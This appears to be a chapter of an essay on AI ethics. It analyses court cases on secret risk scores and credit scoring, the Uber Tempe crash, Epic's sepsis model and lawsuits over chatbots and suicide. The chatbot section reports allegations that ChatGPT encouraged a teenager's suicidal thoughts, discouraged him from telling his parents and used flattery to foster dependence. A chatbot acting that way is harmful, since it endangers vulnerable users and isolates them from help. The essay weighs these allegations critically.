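In *How the machine thinks*, Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguishes three reasons people may fail to understand a system. Companies or states may deliberately keep it secret, people may lack the technical knowledge to understand it, or the model may be too complex to follow at the scale at which it operates.

Secrecy, lack of technical knowledge and model complexity each call for a different remedy. A court can order a company to reveal a secret formula, but that does little for a bus driver who can't read formulas and needs a plain explanation or an expert. If the model is too complex, even experts may not understand how it reached its decision. Developers can sometimes avoid this by choosing a simpler model, or learn something about a complex one by auditing it.

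### A secret formula in a criminal court

The best-known ruling on a secret risk score is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, the program whose unequal error rates ProPublica criticised. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk assessment, and imposed six years in prison and five years of supervision.

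Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret, so Loomis could not learn how COMPAS had weighed the facts about him. He argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 case in which a judge had based a death sentence partly on a report that the defence had not fully seen. The US Supreme Court's leading opinion found this unconstitutional because the defendant had "no opportunity to deny or explain" the information.

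The Wisconsin court thought Loomis was in a better position. He had the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how often police had arrested him (12 times). He could correct a wrong answer or argue that other facts made the score implausible.

But Loomis could not check the formula by checking his answers. If COMPAS gave far too much weight to people's age at their first arrest, he could have confirmed all 21 answers without noticing. He and the state also disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis contended that it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared him with other men. The court held that using gender made the scores more accurate, but it did not establish which description was right.

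The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether the person can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must also give other reasons that support the sentence on their own. Any report with COMPAS scores must carry written warnings, including that the formula is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not individuals, and that no one had yet completed a study of how well the program worked for people in Wisconsin.

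Loomis himself got no remedy. The trial judge had said after the sentencing that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without the scores, and the court accepted this. The judge's statement is weak evidence, because few judges would admit that a secret score had lengthened a sentence, and someone who has already seen a high score can't easily tell what they would have decided without it. At the sentencing, the judge had also listed the risk assessment among the reasons for the sentence.

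Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's own "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". The judges had repeatedly asked both lawyers how the program worked and received few answers, but they had turned down Northpointe's offer to submit a brief about it. Trial judges who receive the written warnings have the same problem. They know to be careful because the formula is secret, but they don't know whether a particular score is too high or too low. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal article, argues that the ruling failed to protect defendants' rights. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, 2017), which left the ruling in place without endorsing it.

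### A model that the judges could not see

Unlike Loomis, who knew that he had a score, most people whose data went into SyRI did not know that the system had assessed them. SyRI was a Dutch government system for detecting fraud in benefits, taxes and employment. It could combine 17 categories of data, including people's work, housing, property and fines. If the combination looked suspicious, the social affairs ministry could issue a "risk report" marking the person as worth investigating. The report could stay in a register for two years, and police and prosecutors could ask for it.

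The law did not require the ministry to tell people that it had processed their data or filed a report about them. It did announce each project in the official gazette, and people could ask whether the register contained a report on them, though few would think to. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*, the government had run pilot projects for nearly a decade without a specific legal basis before parliament approved the system with no meaningful debate.

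Several civil society groups sued. The state told the court that SyRI used a simple decision tree, which gave points for each warning sign and selected cases above a cutoff. The state refused to disclose the warning signs, even to the judges, because people could then adjust their behaviour. The Hague District Court (2020) said it could not check whether the state's description was correct.

The state's worry is reasonable for some warning signs. If investigators look for flats with suspiciously low water use, a fraudster who knows this can leave a tap running. But that doesn't justify withholding the model from judges, who could have examined it in confidence, or failing to tell people about a risk report once an investigation was over.

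The court accepted that fighting fraud was important and that risk profiles could be lawful, but it held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Its main reason was that nobody outside the government could verify how the system worked. People could hardly defend themselves against a risk report. People without a risk report could not check that the state had used their data properly, and the court held that the state owed them transparency too. The court also objected to the amount of data involved and the lack of an independent review before each project.

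Because of the secrecy, the court could not tell whether SyRI discriminated. The state had used it only in so-called problem districts, and the court saw a risk that the model would connect fraud with low income or an immigrant background.

The court declared that the provisions on SyRI had no binding effect for the groups that had sued and the people they represented. It did not order the state to destroy the data or to disclose the models, which the groups could seek through a separate procedure. The people in the register therefore did not learn from the ruling why the system had selected them.

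The state's secrecy also affects what others write about the case. A summary from the University of Antwerp calls SyRI a machine-learning algorithm. The court found that the law left room for such techniques but saw no indication that the government was using them. Someone classifying the case from that summary could easily blame the model's complexity, but the judges could not understand the model because the state refused to show it to them.

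### Who owes the explanation: SCHUFA

The state both ran SyRI and acted on its results, but in consumer credit one company usually calculates a score and another uses it, so each can refer a rejected customer to the other. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023) concerned a German woman, OQ, who did not get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods. It withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret and said that lenders made the decisions.

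The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people special rights when a fully automated decision seriously affects them, including the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The German court that referred the case pointed out a gap in this protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no such information, and the lender might owe it but could not supply it because it didn't have the formula.

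The EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract with the person scored, according to A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision-making under the GDPR*. The GDPR forbids such decisions unless one of its exceptions applies, even if nobody complains.

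This ruling did not give OQ her explanation, because the EU court interprets the law and leaves the dispute to the national court. The administrative court in Wiesbaden still had to decide whether German law provided a valid exception for SCHUFA. The ruling also depends on how much a lender relies on the score, which outsiders will struggle to establish. A bank can always say that its staff also considered other things, as the judge in Wisconsin did.

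### What counts as an explanation: Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that the SCHUFA ruling did not determine how much a company has to explain. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk.

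An Austrian court held in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained the assessment properly. The company had told CK little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, then ruled that the company had done enough, although it had sent CK nothing further. She sued again, and the next court found clear signs that the information was false, since the score the company had sent her showed very good credit.

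A false explanation can be worse than none, because people who receive no reasons at least know that something is missing. Someone who receives a good score may conclude that the problem lies elsewhere and stop asking.

The EU court held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. The ruling deals with all three of Burrell's sources of opacity. A company that invokes a trade secret must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria therefore can't have a rule that trade secrets normally defeat such requests. Sending a complicated formula or a description of every step isn't enough, because most people would not understand either. The company must explain the calculation even if it is complex.

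The case then returned to the court in Vienna, which must decide what Dun & Bradstreet has to provide. That court's expert had recommended giving CK the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. With these she could have checked the calculation, though the list raises a privacy problem. A short explanation in plain language is easier to understand but much harder to verify. The EU court addressed this conflict by having an authority or judge check what the person cannot see.

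The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how different data would have changed the result. A company can work this out even for a model nobody fully understands, by changing one entry and running the program again. But a refusal usually has several such explanations. Suppose CK would have got the contract if she had been three years older, or if she had lived in another postcode. A company could truthfully mention only her age, when the postcode might have revealed that the model was using a proxy for ethnicity.

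In March 2026, the EU court ruled on a dispute about access to personal data. A man had signed up for the newsletter of a German optician, Brillen Rottler, and asked for his data thirteen days later. Mondaq reports that the optician refused and that the case concerned abuse of the right of access. The case did not involve an automated decision, but companies may also try to describe awkward questions about their scores as abusive.

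### Comparing the four cases

The table shows what each person or group could find out before going to court.

| | Loomis | SyRI | SCHUFA | Dun & Bradstreet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a system was involved | Yes | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| How it worked | In outline | A few examples | In outline | Almost nothing |
| Why it gave this result | No | No | No | A misleading account |
| A way to contest the result | Partly, by disputing the answers or the score | Hardly, without knowing of the report | Complaint to the regulator | Complaint to the regulator |

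All four disputes were mainly about deliberate secrecy. Lack of technical knowledge made some of them worse. The Wisconsin judges, for example, wrote that they were in no position to assess the research on COMPAS. None of the disputes was about a model so complex that its own developer could not explain it, although public debate about "black boxes" is largely about such models. This may reflect which cases reach court more than how AI systems work. A judge can order a company to hand over a document, so people have a reason to sue when a company withholds information. They have less to gain from a court order when nobody understands the model.

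### Is transparency only a means?

Loomis's sentence would supposedly have been the same without COMPAS. If so, it is fair to ask what he lost by not knowing the formula. A sceptic about the value of transparency can argue as follows:

1. People need to know how a system judged them so that they can discover unfair treatment or avoidable harm.
2. Some decisions are fair and harm nobody without justification.
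3. In those cases, there is nothing for the person to discover.
4. Therefore, withholding the reasons in those cases costs the person nothing.

On this view, transparency is well worth having because it can reveal other problems with a system, but a lack of transparency does no harm when there are none.

A licensing office's program might correctly refuse to renew a lorry driver's licence because a test shows that the driver's eyesight is too weak, but the office might send a letter that doesn't include the reason. Knowing the reason would still help the driver, who could buy stronger glasses and apply again. The first premise is therefore too narrow, because people also use reasons to decide what to do next.

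The sceptic can accept this and add planning to the list of things transparency is for. So suppose that no glasses would help, the driver is about to retire, and knowing the reason would not change anything the driver does. Many people would still think the office owed the driver an answer.

One explanation appeals to respect for persons. Someone who refuses you without giving reasons treats you as an item to sort rather than as a person who can understand the decision and challenge it. Human Rights Watch (2020) made a related point about SyRI, writing that the ruling supported treating people who need social security as "rights-holders" instead of as suspects under constant surveillance. A welfare recipient whom SyRI never flagged could also object to the system on this ground.

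The courts give some support to both sides. In *Gardner*, the defendant's complaint succeeded because he had no chance to respond to a confidential report, and he did not first have to prove the report wrong. The Hague court likewise required transparency for people without a risk report, but its reason was to let them check that the state had used their data on proper grounds, which seems to treat transparency as a means. The EU court was more explicit, holding that the main purpose of an explanation is to let people express their view and contest the decision.

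One objection to the appeal to respect is that people make many decisions without owing anyone reasons. A voter need not explain a vote to the losing candidate, and nobody has to justify turning down a dinner invitation. The duty to give reasons seems to depend on power. A court or licensing office can impose its decision on someone who has no alternative, and it claims to act by rules that apply to everybody. It is less clear whether a phone company owes the same respect to a customer who can go to a competitor, though that customer may have no real alternative if every competitor uses the same credit agency.

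When a model makes the decision, its weights aren't reasons that anybody held, so listing them for the driver may show no more respect than saying nothing. The driver wants someone at the office to say that weak eyesight justifies the refusal and to take responsibility for that judgment.

Even people who value transparency only as a means should, in practice, want reasons for nearly all serious decisions. On their view, secrecy is acceptable only where a decision was fair and harmless, and the person affected can't know that without seeing the reasons. An organisation's assurance that the decision was correct is not enough, because people would have to rely on the judgment they want to check.

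The dispute still affects what remedy a person is owed. If transparency is only a means, the Wisconsin court was right to give Loomis nothing, provided that the trial judge's assurance was true. If Loomis was owed a chance to answer the evidence against him, he had a claim to a new hearing even if it would have ended in the same sentence. The view that he was owed that chance is more convincing when the penalty is prison, because the state is exercising so much power over a person.

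### Opacity as a cause of other breaches

Opacity can also let other breaches happen or last longer. Suppose a payroll program underpays everyone who works past midnight. Somebody will probably notice within a month if payslips show how each amount was calculated, but the underpayment may continue for years if they show only the total. The missing detail is then a contributing cause of the losses, even though it didn't create the error.

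The British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights states in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) that AI systems are more likely to cause harm because they are opaque and people often don't know when someone is using AI in a way that affects them. The committee adds that the harm can quickly reach a huge number of people because the systems are fast and widely used.

The committee heard about software that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. A worker who doesn't know that software flagged them will argue with a manager about punctuality or attitude, and nobody will examine the software. If the same program wrongly flags a colleague in another branch, neither worker is likely to connect the two cases.

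The committee also found that developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot risks. SCHUFA's argument would similarly have left the lender to answer for a score it could not explain. The committee wants a dedicated AI law, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

Its inquiry received more than 70 written submissions and held ten sessions with witnesses, so it is good evidence of what researchers, companies, campaigners and regulators see as the main problems. It did not measure how often opacity leads to harm. That would require comparing similar systems that differ in how much they reveal, and the organisations that reveal least would be the hardest to study.

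### Recording the two roles separately

A coder can distinguish opacity as a breach from opacity as a cause by checking every case for both. If someone withheld information that the person was owed, there was a breach of transparency. If another breach would have been less likely, shorter or less serious had people understood the system, opacity was a contributing cause of that breach.

In the Dutch childcare scandal, secrecy probably wronged parents in itself and also prolonged other harms, because they could not effectively challenge mistakes they could not see. If Loomis was owed the formula, withholding it wronged him, but nobody has shown that the secrecy led to a wrong sentence. A model's opacity can also prolong unfairness when nothing is hidden. A hospital might publish everything about a complicated model and still take years to notice that it underrates one group of patients.

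Merging the two can badly distort a count. Suppose an organisation withheld information it owed in 20 of 100 cases, and in another 15 nobody withheld anything but a model's complexity hid unfair results. A coder who uses a single label for opacity will report 35 breaches of transparency instead of 20. A coder who treats opacity only as a cause will report none, much as Wei and Zhou did.

Secrecy also hides evidence of other kinds of breach. The SyRI judgment supports labelling the case as a breach of transparency and privacy, but not of fairness, because the judges could not see the model. The accurate entry for fairness is "unknown", since a blank would suggest that someone had looked for discrimination and found none.

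## Nonmaleficence: when a system injures people or puts them at risk

The Hague court ruled against SyRI without asking whether anyone had lost money or health because of it. That question matters for nonmaleficence, the duty not to harm people or put them at unjustified risk, so applying the principle requires deciding what counts as harm.

### What counts as harm

On the most common definition, an event harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. If an infusion pump delivers ten times the prescribed dose and damages a patient's kidneys, it harms her, because the right dose would have left them intact. A drug that slows a fatal illness doesn't harm a patient just because she is sicker than she was last year, since she would have been sicker still without it.

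This definition has trouble with harm that would have happened anyway. Suppose a delivery robot knocks a man over and breaks his wrist, but if it had missed him, he would have slipped on ice two steps later and broken the same wrist. He is no worse off than he would otherwise have been, so by the definition the robot didn't harm him, which is hard to believe. Dropping the comparison would make the broken wrist a harm, but it would also mean that a surgeon who amputates a crushed leg to save a patient's life harms the patient. The philosopher Ben Bradley argued in *Doing Away with Harm* (2012) that no definition handles all the difficult cases and that moral theory should do without the concept. People who classify incidents can't do without it. The AI Incident Database uses the comparison when it leaves out events that would probably have happened in much the same way without AI.

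The definition also includes too much. If your neighbour decides not to give you £500, you are £500 worse off than you would otherwise have been, but your neighbour hasn't harmed you.

Another difficulty is how to treat risks that never lead to injury. By late November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 times that school year when a driverless Waymo taxi illegally passed a stopped school bus. None of the cars hit a child, and Waymo recalled the software in December. Some philosophers think exposure to a risk is itself a harm, while others reply that a child who gets home safely has lost nothing. Including unjustified risk in the definition of nonmaleficence avoids this dispute, but someone still has to decide which risks are justified, because all driving puts people at some risk.

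### Helping, technical safety and due care

Beneficence is the duty to do good, and nonmaleficence is the duty not to harm. A doctor who chooses not to work at a free clinic on Saturday fails to help people, while a doctor who prescribes penicillin to a patient with a recorded allergy harms one. Most people consider the duty not to harm stricter, partly because a person can avoid harming anyone but can't help everyone. Curing two patients also doesn't excuse a hospital for poisoning a third.

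Technical safety concerns whether a system behaves as its developers specified, even when parts of it fail. A driverless car that won't leave the garage because of a bug is faulty but harms nobody. A system with a bad specification can follow it and still kill someone.

An organisation can harm people without doing anything wrong, so two further questions matter. One is foreseeability: would a reasonable person in the organisation's position have expected this kind of harm, even if not the exact event? The other is due care, which means taking the precautions such a person would take. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand expressed due care as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

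B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident without it and L the loss if the accident happens. Suppose a hotel's cleaning robot has a 1 in 200 chance each year of knocking a guest down the stairs, causing an injury valued at £400,000. The expected loss is £2,000 a year, so the hotel should pay £300 a year for a sensor that prevents the accident, but needn't pay £5,000. The formula takes no account of the fact that the hotel saves the money and the guest falls down the stairs. The probability is also often the very thing in dispute.

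### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was testing a system it was still developing on a public road, and Herzberg had not agreed to take part. The best account of her death is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, a US federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame.

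The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The table shows how the software classified her and where it predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and none |
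| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | None |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it treated her as a new object that had never moved. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber could easily have foreseen this, because its training course taught operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they saw them routinely.

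The car had enough time to stop. Uber's software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and took 1.4 seconds to reach that rate. From 44.8 mph, the car would have travelled about 26 metres during the build-up and another 16 metres before stopping. At its actual speed, it covered those 42 metres in about 2.1 seconds, so a correct prediction at any point in the first three seconds after detection would have let it stop in time.

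When the software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to handle emergencies, but the software did not alert her until 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber's design also ruled out emergency braking when it could make a crash less severe but not prevent it.

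The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. With Volvo's braking switched on, the simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly. Still, after the crash Uber changed its radar frequencies and left Volvo's braking on, which shows the conflict could be fixed.

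The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Six seconds before impact, she looked down again for five seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety practices, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

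The ranking of these causes is open to question. People who supervise a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention, which the NTSB calls automation complacency. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. A second employee used to ride in each car, but Uber removed that position in autumn 2017 so that it could run more cars. Uber recorded its operators on camera but seldom checked the recordings. When it did, between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. It had no dedicated safety manager to act on these findings.

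In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Prosecutors charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### A child outside a school

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi with no operator on board hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked car during school drop-off.

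Waymo said its taxi braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the child, and that its model predicted an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If that is right, and a human driver is the proper comparison, the taxi left the child better off.

But Waymo's comparison puts the human driver in the same situation, so it compares reactions but not the choice of speed. A careful driver who saw double-parked cars and children outside a school might already have been driving at 10 mph. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether the taxi had been cautious enough so close to a school.

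### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection, and prompt antibiotics improve a patient's chances of survival. Epic, an American company that makes software for storing patient records, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that repeatedly scores patients' risk of sepsis and can alert staff when the score is high. For years, hardly anyone outside the company tested it.

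*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. A score of 6 or more counted as an alert, a cutoff within the range Epic recommended.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

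The model caught 33 percent of sepsis cases, and 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. For a randomly chosen pair of hospital stays, one with sepsis and one without, the model would give the sepsis patient the higher score 63 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, and Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent.

Many of the 843 correct alerts gave doctors no new information because they were already treating the patient. Only 183 were for patients who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to find one such patient.

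Epic objected that the researchers had not adjusted the model to the hospital, as customers should before using it. This is a fair criticism of the test, but it also means that hospitals that used the model without adjusting it were using it wrongly. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) later found that the model did no better than chance when judged only on scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. Part of its apparent accuracy had come from doctors' own actions, such as ordering tests.

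The results apply to an earlier version of Epic's model. In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had changed how the model defines the onset of sepsis, made it less dependent on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and begun recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data. Each locally trained version also has to be tested at the hospital that uses it.

### Did the missed patients come to harm?

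Suppose a patient develops sepsis in a hospital that uses such a model, and the model gives no alert. If the doctors would not have noticed the illness any sooner without the model, it has failed to help the patient but has not made them worse off, so the missed case seems to be a failure of beneficence.

That changes if staff rely on the model. A nurse may see no alert and decide that a feverish patient can wait, or the hospital may have cut back its routine checks when it bought the software. In either case, the patient would have received antibiotics sooner without the model, so using it did harm. False alarms can also do harm directly, because they take nurses away from other patients and may lead to unnecessary antibiotics.

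Some failures to help also count as harm because someone had a duty to help. A lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer leaves the swimmer no worse off than if no lifeguard had been there, but the lifeguard owed the swimmer a rescue, and the swimmer may have gone into the water only because a lifeguard was on duty. Hospitals similarly owe their patients competent monitoring, so a hospital that lets software do part of that job without checking the software violates nonmaleficence even if its old methods were no better.

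An accuracy study can't establish how many patients a model harmed, because it doesn't show what staff did in response. Measuring that harm requires comparing what happened to patients with and without the alerts. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) came closer with a different sepsis warning system, TREWS, at five hospitals. In-hospital deaths were 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were but did not assign them at random, and wards where staff answer alerts quickly may also provide better care in other ways.

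### Chatbots and self-harm

Harm to people's minds is harder to establish than a collision, and the main disputes about it concern chatbots.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company behind Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, along with its founders and Google. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her allegation that long, intimate conversations with the app's chatbots led to the suicide of her son, Sewell Setzer III, who was 14. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the claims proceed, including claims that treated the app as a defective product. The parties then settled, so no jury considered what had caused the death.

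Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that the company is still operating while it looks for a buyer. US bankruptcy law normally pauses lawsuits against a bankrupt company, so families with open claims may have to compete with its other creditors.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his parents, according to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*. In February 2026 a judge combined the case with eleven others. OpenAI supported combining the cases and the Raines opposed it, according to the San Francisco Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's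 *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases in the original request to combine them concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

The combined cases are still at an early stage. In August a new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports.

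| | Garcia | Raine |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged | Intimate conversations with chatbots led to a boy's death | ChatGPT encouraged a boy's suicidal thoughts and isolated him from his parents |
| Admitted | Nothing about the cause | Safeguards can weaken in long conversations |
| Settled | Yes | No settlement reported |
| Found by a court | Nothing about the cause | Nothing about the cause |

OpenAI made the admission in a blog post, *Helping people when they need it most*, on the day the Raines sued. It didn't admit that weakened safeguards had contributed to Adam's death.

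### The dispute over causes

The Raines rely mainly on the record of Adam's conversations. They allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet nobody intervened. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they also allege OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm. If true, this is strong evidence about foreseeability and due care. It is weaker evidence about the cause of death, because a company can ignore a danger that turns out not to cause the harm.

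OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply to the court in November 2025. It said that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use and got around the safeguards. The company filed the full conversations under seal, so outsiders can't check whether either side's excerpts are representative.

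The two accounts are compatible. Suicide usually has several causes, and someone who already has suicidal thoughts may be especially vulnerable to a chatbot that agrees with them. A hundred suggestions to seek help also don't cancel whatever else ChatGPT told Adam. California courts generally ask whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, and it doesn't have to be the only cause. But if Adam would have died at about the same time without ChatGPT, it was not a cause in the ordinary sense, and conversation logs can't show whether he would have.

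The unusually flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 can be ruled out as a cause of Adam's death, because it came out about two weeks after he died. The plaintiffs' complaint about flattery must therefore concern the earlier version.

Evidence about users in general doesn't settle individual cases. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is about 1.2 million of its 800 million users each week. Some of them would die by suicide even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, so a growing number of lawsuits doesn't show that ChatGPT raises the risk. ChatGPT may also have persuaded some people to get help, which would count in OpenAI's favour under beneficence but would not excuse a death that the company could have prevented with reasonable care.

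Researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a four-week experiment with 981 people in 2025. Those who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and conversation but not the amount of use, so people who were already lonely may have used it more.

The plaintiffs' lawyers go beyond this evidence in their request to combine the cases, where they write that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users". They add that human-like mannerisms are foreseeably harmful to vulnerable people, but oddly cite a pilot study of chatbots meant to ease the psychological burden on young cancer patients.

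Eight American states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states mainly allege that OpenAI falsely presented its products as safe. This may be easier to prove than the families' claims, because the states can compare what OpenAI told the public with what it knew and do not have to show why a particular person died. Private plaintiffs filed five more suits that week. One concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026).

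### Three ways to fall short of due care

In Tempe, the software failed to recognise a hazard, and the people and equipment that should have compensated were either missing or, in the case of people, not paying attention. Much of this was fixable with ordinary engineering. Uber later simulated the crash with revised software, which detected Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped the car in time. The result is Uber's own, but the software changes address the faults in the NTSB's timeline.

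Hospitals failed to test the sepsis model on their own patients before using it. A hospital could have run the model silently for a few months and compared its scores with which patients developed sepsis. The Michigan study was essentially this test, but it was done after hundreds of hospitals already had the model. Silent testing is cheap and puts no patient at extra risk, so skipping it is hard to justify under Hand's formula.

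The chatbot cases are different if the plaintiffs are right, because the product would have done harm by working as its developer wanted. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI designed several features to make people dependent: memory for intimate details, human-like empathy, flattery, constant availability and a tendency to keep conversations going. In Hoffmann's classification of harm mechanisms, this would come closest to integration harm. A more capable chatbot might hold a lonely teenager's attention even better, so improving the technology could make the problem worse.

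It is still only an allegation that OpenAI designed its chatbot's memory and flattery to hold users' attention. Memory also saves people from repeating themselves, and many people prefer a friendly chatbot to a cold one, so a feature can hold attention without having been designed to. OpenAI's internal documents could show whether it measured how these features affected distressed users and what it did with the results. An experiment could also test the features by giving some adult volunteers a chatbot without memory or flattery and checking whether they become less dependent on it than volunteers whose chatbot has both.

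## How often each value is breached, and why the counts disagree

OpenAI could estimate what share of ChatGPT's users show signs of suicidal planning because it knows how many people use ChatGPT. People who count ethical breaches rarely know how many people use the systems involved. They know how many cases reached a repository and how they labeled those cases, and their rankings of the most common breaches differ.

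### Four rankings

Wei and Zhou's sample of 150 incidents is the oldest. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, a Carnegie Mellon University study, covers 499 incidents involving generative AI. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) sorts 962 incidents by who suffered the harm. The fourth ranking comes from MIT's AI Incident Tracker.

| Study | Incidents | Period | What it counts | Most common categories |
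|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and Zhou | 150, mainly from the AIID | 2010–2021 | Ethical issues, as many as apply | Bad performance (48), racial discrimination (38), physical safety (32) |
| *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* | 499, from the AIID and AIAAIC | Published 2025 | Harms, up to two per incident | Autonomy (178), political and economic (106), misinformation (84) |
| Richards and colleagues | 962, from the AIID | To March 2025 | Groups harmed, as many as apply | The public (39%), users (35%), vulnerable individuals (34%) |
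| MIT | About 1,600, from the AIID | To 2026 | Risk domains, one per incident | Malicious actors, then system safety, failures and limitations |

No two rows have the same top category, and only the oldest study's labels resemble values. "Autonomy" in the second row mostly covers impersonation (108 labels) and the loss of copyright or of rights in one's own face and voice (69). The table omits the study of 202 privacy and ethical incidents because that study ranks causes.

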